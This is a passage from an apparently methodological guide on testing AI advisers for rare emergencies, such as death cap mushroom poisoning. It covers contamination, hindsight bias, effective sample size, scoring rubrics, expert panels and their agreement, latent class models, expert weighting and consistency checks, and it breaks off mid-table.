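Near misses are as informative as disasters, but people seldom write them down. Fadurudeen's study began with a near miss during a flash flood warning in Tucson, when a version of the assistant without access to alerts said there were none, although two were active. Fadurudeen then logged alerts in 61 American cities as they happened, because the weather service's interface provides only current ones. The logging computer was asleep 77% of the time, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for tornadoes and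 flash floods. The final set contained no alerts of the highest severity. An early version included ten tsunami warnings, but these turned out to be test broadcasts.

Experts can write cases for situations that have never happened. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) describes ten invented military crises, each with a file of ten to twelve documents. The model being tested has to set out the problem as a military staff would before making a plan, and a second model marks its answer against requirements written by experts, 1,257 in all. Muse Spark 1.3, the best of twenty models, met 62% of the requirements. Models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer. No human staff did the same exercise, so the 62% is as hard to interpret as MYCIN's first 75%.

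Cases like these take a lot of expert time, and ten crises are too few to separate models with similar scores. The cases are also limited to what experts can imagine. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that two of them wrote all the scenarios and that their national and institutional background may have affected which situations they covered.

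*Hazard analysis* makes the search for cases more systematic by starting with a harm and working back through its possible causes. For the mushroom example, it might go like this:

1. The person reaches hospital too late for treatment to save their liver.
2. They waited because they believed the illness was minor or over.
3. They believed this because the model blamed a stomach bug or took the end of the vomiting as a good sign.
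4. The model did so because the person left out the mushrooms, misremembered when they ate, or said that a phone app had identified the mushrooms as edible.

Testers can write a test case for each cause in the last step, even if nobody has recorded such an incident. But the method doesn't show how common these cases are, and it misses any causes nobody thinks of.

Testers can also take one case and vary it systematically. Jensen and colleagues turned 151 scenarios about nuclear policy into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. In the crisis and war scenarios, eight models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time on average when advising North Korea, but 10% when advising the United States. Since the rest of the prompt was identical, the country must explain the difference. The researchers don't call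 this a bias, because countries have different nuclear strategies and some of the variation may be appropriate. The six mushroom situations left after grouping inputs would be good cases to start varying this way. But varying a case can't reveal a kind of emergency that the tester has overlooked.

Language models can write cases quickly and cheaply, but someone has to check them. Badhe and colleagues explain that models learn common patterns better than rare ones, so a model asked for poisoning cases is likely to produce the textbook versions. Automatically generated questions can also contain clues to their own answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined a set of yes-or-no questions that other researchers had generated from news reports. Even weak classifiers, much simpler programs than language models, answered over 80% correctly.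 Many were also oddly specific, such as whether a body would turn up in a bin on a particular block in Detroit.

For most tests of rare situations, it makes sense to use hazard analysis to decide which cases are needed, take as many as possible from records, and ask experts to write the rest. Models can then help produce variants.

The choice of cases can affect the score more than the choice of model. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies with 39,529 cases. On average, the models ranked the right disease first 43% of the time, though this figure is out of date because more than half the results came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The average was 52% on the RareBench collection and 22% on Phenopacket Store, a bigger gap than the one between types of system. Diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million made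 up 29% of RareBench and 53% of Phenopacket Store. This may explain much of the gap, although the collections differ in other ways too.

The way a test set is built can leave some abilities untested. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes that its rare-disease test always includes the right diagnosis among the candidates, so it can't show whether a model would detect that none of them fits. Advice on unprecedented situations depends on this ability, so tests of that advice need some cases that match nothing on record.

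### When the model may have read the outcome

A language model's training data may include a historical case and its outcome, a problem testers call *contamination*. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a government loan to Kodak in 2020, after which the company's shares soared. The training data probably include both the announcement and the next day's reports, so a model asked to predict the loan's effect may repeat the reported outcome instead of forecasting it. If a model was trained this summer, its data may also include reports about the 29-year-old man who died in the Californian mushroom outbreak. Nguyen and colleagues considered contamination a possible source of bias in 18 of the 19 results they combined.

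Even a vague memory of an outcome can inflate a model's forecasting score. Zhang and Stadie (2026) calculate this effect in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* for forecasts scored by squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a 40% chance to something that did happen. Its squared error would be (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by 75%, to (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the error.

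One check for contamination is to give a model the start of a published case and ask for the exact sentences that follow. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* did this with 106 psychiatric cases, cutting each after the third sentence and again at the midpoint. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* used a similar check and notes that a close match is strong evidence of memorisation, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. For example, a model could retain the fact that the patient died without retaining the wording of the case.

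Another common check for memorisation compares a model's scores on cases from before and after its *training cutoff*, the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can mislead. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier of these questions, probably because a model knows more about the world close to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie suggest comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way.

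The simplest remedy is to use cases that are more recent than the training data. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers' published cutoffs are unreliable and recommend using the model's release date instead, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Testing a model that can search the web requires further precautions, because date limits on searches often fail. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results still prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known during the COVID-19 pandemic.

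*MedCaseAgent* (2026) applies this remedy by testing models on medical case reports published after January 2026, with labels for rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones. But new cases of the rarest events arrive slowly. California usually has only a handful of amatoxin poisonings a year, so collecting enough for a modest test set would take a decade. Older cases are easier to collect, but all 67 case studies in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* came from books published between 2020 and 2023, so the paper had no newer cases to compare them with.

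Writing new cases avoids the wait. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* used 500 clinical cases that its researchers created from scratch. The documents in MA-Bench were also new, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have since released them, so future models may train on them.

### Cases written with hindsight

A historical case can be too easy even if the model has never seen it. Whoever wrote it up knew the ending and probably kept the facts that pointed to it. *DiagTrace* (2026), a test built from 225 published case reports, acknowledges that such reports are selective and arrange events to suit the article, which may not be the order in which doctors learned of them. Raw hospital records are messier but can have the same fault. Eiz AlDin and colleagues took their patients' signs and symptoms from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a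 hospital stay. The summaries may include findings that nobody had when the diagnosis was still in doubt.

The tester can fix this by cutting the file off at the moment of decision. In the mushroom example, that is ten hours after the meal, when the person is at home and has just started vomiting. The tester should remove the blood tests, the name of the mushroom and any medical phrase such as "delayed onset", but keep irrelevant details the person might have mentioned, such as a takeaway the day before or a colleague with a stomach bug. Someone who doesn't know the outcome can then read the case and say whether it still gives the answer away.

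Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did something similar with their invented crises. Their experts also wrote documents that a staff would produce only after finishing its analysis, and used them to draw up the requirements, but no model received them. The documents that models did receive include unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures, and part of the score depends on noticing these problems.

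A tester can go further and make the model ask for the facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) converts published cases into exercises in which the model starts with very little information and decides what to find out. *Hx2Dx* (2026) presents each case in two forms. In one, the model has up to 50 turns to ask questions and request tests, and in the other it gets all the same evidence at once. The difference between the scores shows how much the model loses by failing to gather evidence. For the mushroom eater, the opening message might be "I've been throwing up since four this morning", and the tester would reveal the mushrooms only if the model asked about food.

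### How much variants are worth

Varying a few cases can quickly produce hundreds of answers, but the answers to variants of one case tend to be right or wrong together. A model that doesn't account for the apparent recovery in death cap poisoning will probably fail most variants in which the vomiting has stopped, and those failures are largely the same error repeated.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise result:

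n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of variants per case, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to variants of the same case. If ρ is 0, the variants are as informative as separate cases. If ρ is 1, the model gets all variants of a case right or all wrong, so n_eff is the number of cases. The denominator is called the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to Kish's work on survey sampling.

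Suppose a tester writes 10 mushroom cases with 20 variants each, and ρ is 0.4 (invented figures). The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.6, so the 200 answers are equivalent to 200 / 8.6, or about 23, independent answers. If the model gets 90% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Treating all 200 answers as independent would give a margin of about 4 points.

Adding variants soon adds little information. With ρ at 0.4, ten cases can't be worth more than 10 / 0.4 = 25 independent answers, however many variants the tester writes. Spreading the same 200 answers over more cases helps much more.

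| Cases | Variants of each | Total answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 23 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 43 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 143 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Asking the same question repeatedly also gives more information about one case without adding a new one. It is still worth doing because a single answer can be unrepresentative. When Jensen and colleagues put each crisis prompt to a model five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts.

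Ignoring these correlations can make a result look far more certain than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for groups of related questions could more than triple the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in a score. It recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 responses but treated the 151 scenarios as their sample, calculating a result for each scenario and then averaging those results. Another approach, available as software from *evalci* (2026), estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole cases at random, along with all their variants. Neither approach makes up for having very few cases. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that some standard methods for grouped data need about 50 groups, and an estimate of ρ from ten cases would be rough.

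Testers can also include related cases unintentionally. Fadurudeen's 69 alert cases covered only 59 separate events, because the logger saved some alerts again when other alerts in the same place began or ended.

### What to score in an answer

In *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, researchers at New York University suggest judging high-stakes advice by asking "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" They use the example of domestic abuse, where a technically correct instruction for securing a phone can be dangerous if an abusive partner controls the phone and would notice the change.

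That question leads to five things to mark, which are shown below for the mushroom eater.

| Dimension | What the grader asks | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | Is this what the person should do? | "Rest and drink plenty of fluids" |
| Right urgency | Does it say how soon? | "See your doctor this week" |
| Fit | Does it use what the person said about their situation? | Ignores a daughter who ate the same meal |
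| Feasibility | Can the person do it? | Tells someone who can't stop vomiting to drive to hospital |
| Sources | Are the sources real, current and suitable? | Relies on a forum post claiming that cooking makes any mushroom safe |

Graders also need a list of what a good answer should contain, because omissions are easy to overlook. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used keywords to sort the requirements that models failed to meet. They classed about 60% as outright omissions and under 2% as wrong or unsupported statements, and left 28% unclassified. They list harmful mistakes separately from requirements. Meeting a requirement earns 2, 5 or 9 points depending on its importance, and making a harmful mistake loses 5 or 9. They divide the total by the maximum possible.

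Adding up the points this way can hide the danger in an answer. Suppose a tester gives 9 points for telling the mushroom eater to go to hospital now, 5 for explaining the ten-hour delay, 5 for sending anyone else who ate the meal, 2 for taking the leftovers along and 2 for giving the poison centre's number, for a maximum of 23. One answer does all of this but loses 9 points for adding that there is no need to go if the vomiting stops. It scores 14/23, or 0.61. Another answer says only "go to hospital now" and scores 9/23, or 0.39, although it is much safer to follow.

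Critical errors therefore need a separate count, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report. Four of the models they compared met more of the requirements than GPT-6 Astra, but it made the fewest critical errors. It still averaged 1.4 per answer.

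## Building a reference standard from experts who disagree

Someone has to decide which action and degree of urgency the test will count as right. Miller (2002), in *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance*, argues that evaluators should use expert opinion only when they can find no reliable external standard. A biopsy can settle some diagnoses, and researchers can sometimes follow patients until the illness becomes clear. For advice on urgency, *Symptom checkers* similarly recommends that a panel review how each patient's symptoms developed and decide which action would have been appropriate.

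Knowing how a case ended may sway a panel, just as it can sway graders. Testers should therefore ask the panel what the person should do based on the facts available ten hours after the meal, and use the follow-up only to find out whether the person was in danger.

### Three jobs for experts

Hripcsak and Wilcox (2002), in *Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects*, distinguish three jobs that experts can do in an evaluation. In the mushroom example, they would look like this:

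- **Writing the standard:** toxicologists read the case and record what the person should do.
- **Judging:** toxicologists read the model's answer and say whether it is acceptable.
- **Serving as a comparison:** emergency doctors answer the same message, and the tester marks their answers in the same way as the model's.

A written standard can be reused for every new version of a model, while judges have to read each new set of answers. But judges can recognise a good answer that nobody foresaw. With either method, the people whose answers are compared with the model's should not be the ones who set the standard, because they would then be judged partly against themselves. MYCIN's third study kept the two groups separate.

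### Designing the panel

The first decision is who sits on the panel. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 318 medical studies and found that the typical panel had three members, usually from the same specialty. In the mushroom case, three emergency doctors might never have treated a death cap patient, so the panel needs at least one toxicologist. Readers often can't check who sat on a study's panel. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, a review of research on sorting disaster victims by urgency, found that two-thirds of the studies gave no details of their reference standard.

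The right number of experts depends on how consistently they judge. Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues (1999), in *A reliability study for evaluating information extraction from radiology reports*, had 24 physicians decide from written X-ray reports whether patients had certain conditions. The reliability of a single physician averaged 0.80, where 1 would mean that differences between ratings came entirely from differences between cases. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 depending on the condition. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

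R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three raters who each have a reliability of 0.80 have a combined reliability of 0.92, but it takes six to reach that level if each has a reliability of 0.67. Adding raters cancels out individual quirks but doesn't correct a mistake that all of them make.

The tester must next decide whether to show the panel the model's answer. Kellerhuis and colleagues found that 18% of studies gave the panel the result of the test under evaluation. This gives the panel more information, but members may adopt the result, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. The researchers recommend withholding it. Two studies in an earlier review, *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, had the panel decide once without the result and again with it. This suits rare cases, because if a model names the death cap, the panel may consider a possibility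 it had overlooked. The tester should keep both verdicts, since only the first is independent of the model.

Judges don't need to know who wrote the answers they grade. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source. *Periodontitis Risk Assessment and Prevention Planning* describes another way to avoid this bias. The researchers told three gum-disease specialists that an AI had written every answer, and revealed only afterwards that people had written some of them.

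Testers must also decide whether the experts should discuss the cases. In the review by Kellerhuis and colleagues, 33% of studies combined independent verdicts and 27% had the panel discuss every case. Another 11% discussed only the cases on which members disagreed, and 8% brought in an extra expert to break ties. The rest did not make their method clear.

Discussion matters most when one member knows something the others don't, like the one expert in five who suspected a death cap in the earlier example. It gives her a chance to explain why the ten-hour delay matters, though she may give in to a confident colleague. Collecting written verdicts before the discussion keeps a record of her initial opinion either way.

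A tester can check whether a different panel would have reached the same conclusions. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, researchers divided six experts into two panels and gave both the same 20 patients. Each of the other patients went to only one panel, so the check added little work.

### One answer, a range or a distribution

Suppose ten experts consider the mushroom case. Seven would send the person to hospital now, two would send them later today, and one would wait. A reference standard based on these votes can take three forms.

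| Form | Standard | Mark for "go later today" |
|---|---|---|
| One label | Now | Wrong |
| Range of acceptable answers | Now or later today | Right |
| Distribution | Now 70%, later today 20%, wait 10% | Chosen by 20% of experts |

A single label is easy to score but hides disagreement among the experts. A range is fairer when several actions are reasonable, though someone has to decide where it ends. Xiao and colleagues' panel set such ranges for questions about breathing problems. A distribution keeps all the information, but its percentages describe opinions, so if 10% of experts choose waiting, that doesn't mean the person has a 10% chance of being safe at home or that waiting is 10% acceptable.

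Experts who disagree about the diagnosis may still agree about what to do. The four experts who diagnosed a stomach bug might all accept that nobody can rule out death cap poisoning from a message, and so recommend going to hospital. Testers should therefore ask each expert separate questions about what is probably wrong, what dangerous possibilities remain, and what the person should do.

Evaluators should also let experts say that the evidence is insufficient. Miller gives the example of a patient with a fever, joint pain, a rash and abdominal pain. One source might call this lupus and a panel might call it Lyme disease, but a truly expert opinion would be that the findings don't establish any diagnosis. He adds that experts rarely say so when consulted as experts. Only 5% of the studies Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed asked panel members how certain they were.

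Xiao and colleagues dropped disputed cases. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against doing so because it makes a test look more accurate than it is.

### When 90% agreement means little

Experts can agree on most cases and still disagree on the important ones. In the invented example below, two physicians each mark two sets of 100 model answers as dangerous or safe. Dangerous answers are common in the first set and rare in the second. *Cohen's kappa* is the kappa introduced earlier, calculated for two raters.

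| | Dangerous answers common | Dangerous answers rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "dangerous" | 45 | 1 |
| Only the first says "dangerous" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says "dangerous" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "safe" | 45 | 89 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the right-hand column, each physician calls 6% of answers dangerous. Chance agreement is therefore 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. The physicians agree 90% of the time because most answers are plainly safe, but of the 11 answers that at least one of them calls dangerous, both call only one dangerous.

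A low kappa based on so few dangerous answers is uncertain. Kappa would have risen to about 0.29 if the second physician had marked two answers differently, flagging one more that the first had called dangerous and passing one that only she had flagged. Reporting the four counts as well as kappa would help, as would having two physicians each mark extra answers that someone suspects are dangerous.

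*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found the same pattern among ten physicians who marked the answers of five models. On a core set of 200 questions, pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, but the mean kappa was only 0.612. The gap between the two measures was widest for the two models that had only 13.6% and 16.6% of their answers marked correct.

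The physicians agreed far less about which questions were difficult. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.598 for correctness but 0.208 for difficulty. A tester who asks a single doctor to pick the hard cases may therefore get a different selection than another doctor would make.

Agreement can be higher when physicians grade answers against specific criteria. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians checked a model's answers to 159 questions against 1,296 criteria, with a mean kappa of 0.81. But on criteria about how the model applied medical evidence, individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Detailed criteria seem to improve agreement most when they require less interpretation.

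### Estimating judges' errors without the truth

Statisticians can estimate how often each judge is wrong without knowing any of the right answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for doing this with clinicians who assess the same patients. Such methods are called *latent class models* because the true class of each case, such as emergency or not, is latent, or hidden.

Suppose three judges independently mark each case as an emergency or not. Their votes can form eight patterns, from three "yes" votes to three "no" votes. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so seven determine the eighth. There are also seven unknowns: the share of true emergencies, each judge's sensitivity, and each judge's *specificity*, the share of non-emergencies they correctly identify.

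Each frequency gives an equation. If p is the share of emergencies, and Se and Sp are the sensitivities and specificities, the frequency of three "yes" votes is:

P(yes, yes, yes) = p·Se₁·Se₂·Se₃ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

The first part counts emergencies that all three judges catch, and the second counts harmless cases that all three wrongly flag. Seven equations with seven unknowns normally have one solution if we also assume that the judges do better than chance. Without that assumption, a mirror-image solution in which "yes" means "no" fits equally well.

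Two judges are not enough, because they provide three frequencies for five unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough if researchers apply them to two populations, which gives six frequencies for six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which uses their approach, lists three requirements: the disease must be more common in one population, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests must err independently.

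In practice, a computer usually finds the solution by repeated approximation:

1. Start with the majority vote as a guess at the truth for each case.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates from those guesses.
3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability that each case is an emergency.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Here is an invented set of votes on 2,000 cases, in which the three judges happen to be equally good.

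| Judges who say "emergency" | Cases |
|---|---|
| 3 | 155 |
| 2 | 161 |
| 1 | 442 |
| 0 | 1,242 |

In the solution, 300 cases (15%) are emergencies, and each judge catches 80% of emergencies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases. A case flagged by two of the three judges then has about a 72% chance of being an emergency. A tester can use that probability instead of treating the majority vote as certainly right.

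These estimates assume that the judges err independently. Suppose there are really 400 emergencies, but the judges' textbook doesn't cover 100 of them, such as cases of death cap poisoning with an unusually early onset. The judges flag these 10% of the time, as often as they flag harmless cases. The votes will be the same as before, so the method will again give 300 emergencies and a sensitivity of 80%. The true sensitivity is (0.8 × 300 + 0.1 × 100) / 400, or 62.5%.

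Adding more judges who learned from the same textbook would not help, because they would treat the 100 cases as harmless too. The same is true of model graders that share training data or come from the same developer, and three such graders may provide little more information than one. Peer prediction, which scores judges by comparing their answers with other judges', also has trouble with errors that all the judges share.

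Some dependence is easier to handle. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes how medical tests can err together because they measure the same substance, or because they all work less well on mild disease. Statisticians can model these links, ideally using knowledge of how the tests work. But the estimates then depend to some extent on which model they choose, according to *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*. For rare situations, it is safer to include judges with different training and to check at least a few cases against laboratory results.

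### Weighting experts by their record

In Roger Cooke's *Classical Model*, experts answer the questions of interest, which have no known answers, along with *calibration questions* from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the calibration questions, or will learn them later, but the experts don't know them when they respond. The organisers then give more weight to experts who did well on these questions.

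In the mushroom case, the question of interest might be how many of 1,000 people who start vomiting ten hours after eating unidentified wild mushrooms have amatoxin poisoning. A calibration question might be how many calls about mushrooms a certain poison centre received last October. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

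The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. *Statistical accuracy* measures how plausible the expert's results would be if each stated range had a 90% chance of containing the true value. *Information* is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, but experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight. The next table uses invented results and information scores, and it simplifies statistical accuracy to the chance of at least as many misses out of ten as the expert had.

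| Expert | True values outside the range | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 0.26 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 60% |
| B | 1 of 10 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 40% |
| C | 7 of 10 | 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0.00003 | 0% |

Suppose A gives a 30% chance that more than 50 of the 1,000 people have been poisoned, B gives 10% and C gives 90%. With weights of 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, the combined estimate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%. Equal weights would give 43%.

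*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts. Performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 when tested on the same questions used to set them. Because that test favours performance weights, Colson and Cooke also set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights then had the better combined score in 26 studies, a result with about a one in a thousand probability of happening by chance.

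Their advantage came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, they were about twice as informative as equal weights but somewhat less statistically accurate. Colson and Cooke consider the loss in accuracy small, but it could still matter for a tail case, because a range that is too narrow may leave out the extreme value the tester is worried about.

Earlier checks gave mixed results. Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. He left out each calibration question in turn and predicted it using weights based on the others. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to performance weights. In their example, one expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight. But if one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight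 of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance when it should be 50%. The criticism is sound, though Cooke has an obvious interest in his own method. His preferred check also has a weakness, because with ten calibration questions each test uses only two.

A more basic objection is that experts who do well on the calibration questions may not do well on the question of interest. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions of interest, so most of the evidence concerns whether performance on some calibration questions predicts performance on others. This is a serious gap for rare situations. Expert C might be the only one who has treated death cap patients but be bad at estimating how many calls a poison centre gets, in which case the weighting would discard the most relevant opinion.

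Testers can reduce this risk by choosing calibration questions close to the tail, such as the results of past mushroom outbreaks that the experts haven't studied. They can also report both the weighted answer and the answer with equal weights. If the two lead to different advice, readers should know that the advice depends on the choice of weights. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, so it makes most sense for a few important quantities, not for every answer in a test.

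### How uncertain answers make weak models look expert

When experts disagree about the reference answers, a weak model can look as good as an expert. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a calculation. If 60% of experts choose the majority answer to each question, another expert from the same group will match the majority about 60% of the time, and has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching it on at least 80 of 100 questions. If 90% of experts choose the majority answer, that chance is 99%. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions scores about 50% in both cases, which is close to the expert's 60% but far from 90%.

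The researchers tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had set the reference answers, and three others served as a comparison. The table shows F1 scores for an enlarged heart and for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Finding | Agreement among the five | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 |
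|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Support devices | 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Enlarged heart | 5 of 5 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Enlarged heart | All X-rays | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

For an enlarged heart, the model scored only half as high as the five radiologists when they were unanimous, though its overall score of 0.66, compared with their 0.68, made it seem nearly as good. The model is outdated, but the problem lies in the reference answers, so it would affect a newer model too.

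The result for support devices is more convincing than the one for an enlarged heart. Only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays (3.7%) showed an enlarged heart. The model's other scores imply that it found four of the six and wrongly flagged about 13 normal hearts, so a few X-rays could have changed its F1 score considerably. This will often happen with rare conditions, because few positive cases remain in each group once testers divide the cases by how much the experts agreed.

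Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 201,000 breast-cancer screenings from Germany. They had no separate doctors to compare with the reference answers, so they scored one of the two doctors who had set them. When the two doctors agreed, the human F1 score therefore had to be a perfect 1.00. The AI's was 0.11, but this gap is little evidence of how much better doctors were than the AI.

They recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when overall scores are below 80%, and stating the number of cases and experts at each level. A tiebreaker's verdict should count as one more opinion, because a different tiebreaker might have decided the other way.

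Cases on which the experts all agree are the best for telling good advisers from bad ones, but they may be the easiest, and the experts may all be wrong about some of them. If most experts disagree about the cases that matter, getting more facts about a few of them, such as a laboratory's identification of the mushroom, will probably help more than adding hundreds of disputed cases.

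## Checks that need no known answer

Even without a reliable panel or laboratory results, testers can catch some errors by comparing a model's answers. Suppose a model's answer to the mushroom eater is to go to hospital now, but its answer to someone who reports the same facts in different words is to stay at home. At least one of those answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Such *consistency checks* are a form of *metamorphic testing*, which software engineers have used since the 1990s for programs whose individual outputs they can't verify. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the principle formally. If questions x₁, x₂ and so on stand in a relation P, then their true answers y₁, y₂ and so on must stand in a relation Q:

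P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The tester puts the questions to the model and checks whether its answers satisfy Q, the relation that holds among the true answers. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong. The tester has to know the relation, but not the true answers themselves. Searching an expert system's rules for contradictions relied on similar logic, but a tester can only find a language model's contradictions by asking it questions.

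### The main relations

The examples in this table are invented.

| Relation | What the tester asks | Answers that can't all be right |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant change must not alter the advice | The same message signed "Maria" and signed "Mark" | Hospital now for Maria, rest at home for Mark |
| An added danger sign must not lower the urgency | The same message with and without the danger sign | Hospital now without it, rest at home with it |
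| The probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility must sum to one | The chance that the main cause is amatoxins, another mushroom poison, or anything else | 30%, 50% and 45% |
| A joint event can't be likelier than either part | The chance of liver failure, and of liver failure followed by a transplant | 10% and 15% |

The two relations about probabilities are mathematical, so they hold for any subject if the questions are worded carefully. The other two depend on someone's judgement of what is irrelevant or dangerous.

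*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of the first relation. The researchers wrote one description of a patient with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and changed only the patient's demographic details. They gave each version to three models 30 times. They chose symptoms with an unclear cause but clear urgency, so a difference in urgency between versions would be hard to justify.

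Testers can easily mistake a relevant detail for an irrelevant one. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, tested three small statistical models that predict heart disease. They counted a violation whenever swapping the patient's sex noticeably changed the predicted risk. This happened for 28% to 87% of patients, depending on the model. But men and women differ in their risk of heart disease, so some of these changes may have been correct.

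When the researchers increased ST depression, a warning sign on a heart tracing, each of the same three models lowered the predicted risk for at least 77% of patients. When three different models all get a well-known warning sign backwards, the tester should first rule out a fault in the data, such as swapped labels for sick and healthy patients. Wu and colleagues plan to have two or three intensive-care physicians review each relation and to revise or drop any that fewer than 80% of the physicians accept, but they had not yet done so for this pilot study.

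### A danger sign in the mushroom case

A tester could apply the second relation by writing two messages. The first is "I ate wild mushrooms last night and I can't stop throwing up." The second is the same but adds "It started about ten hours after the meal." The delay makes amatoxin poisoning more likely, so the advice given in response to the second message should be at least as urgent as the advice given for the first.

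Suppose the model answers the first message with "go to hospital now" but answers the second by saying that poisonous mushrooms would have caused symptoms sooner, so this is probably a stomach bug and the person should rest. These answers contradict each other, so the tester can record an error without knowing what the person ate.

A smaller drop is weaker evidence. If the advice goes from "now" to "later today", a panel that allows a range of answers might accept either answer for both messages. The tester should decide before the test how large a drop counts as a violation.

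The danger sign must also make the situation more dangerous whatever else is true. A high fever, though alarming, might point towards an infection rather than poisoning, so toxicologists should approve each sign in advance. The tester should also ask for the answer in the same format each time, since the format can affect the advice.

The same method works for facts that sound reassuring but shouldn't be. Adding "I've stopped vomiting and feel much better" to the second message should not make the advice less urgent, because people with death cap poisoning can seem to recover when they haven't.

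### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues wanted a way to test models that are better at a task than any human judge. Of the models they tried, only the chess engines were that good. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position should leave the rating almost the same.

| Change | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
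|---|---|---|---|
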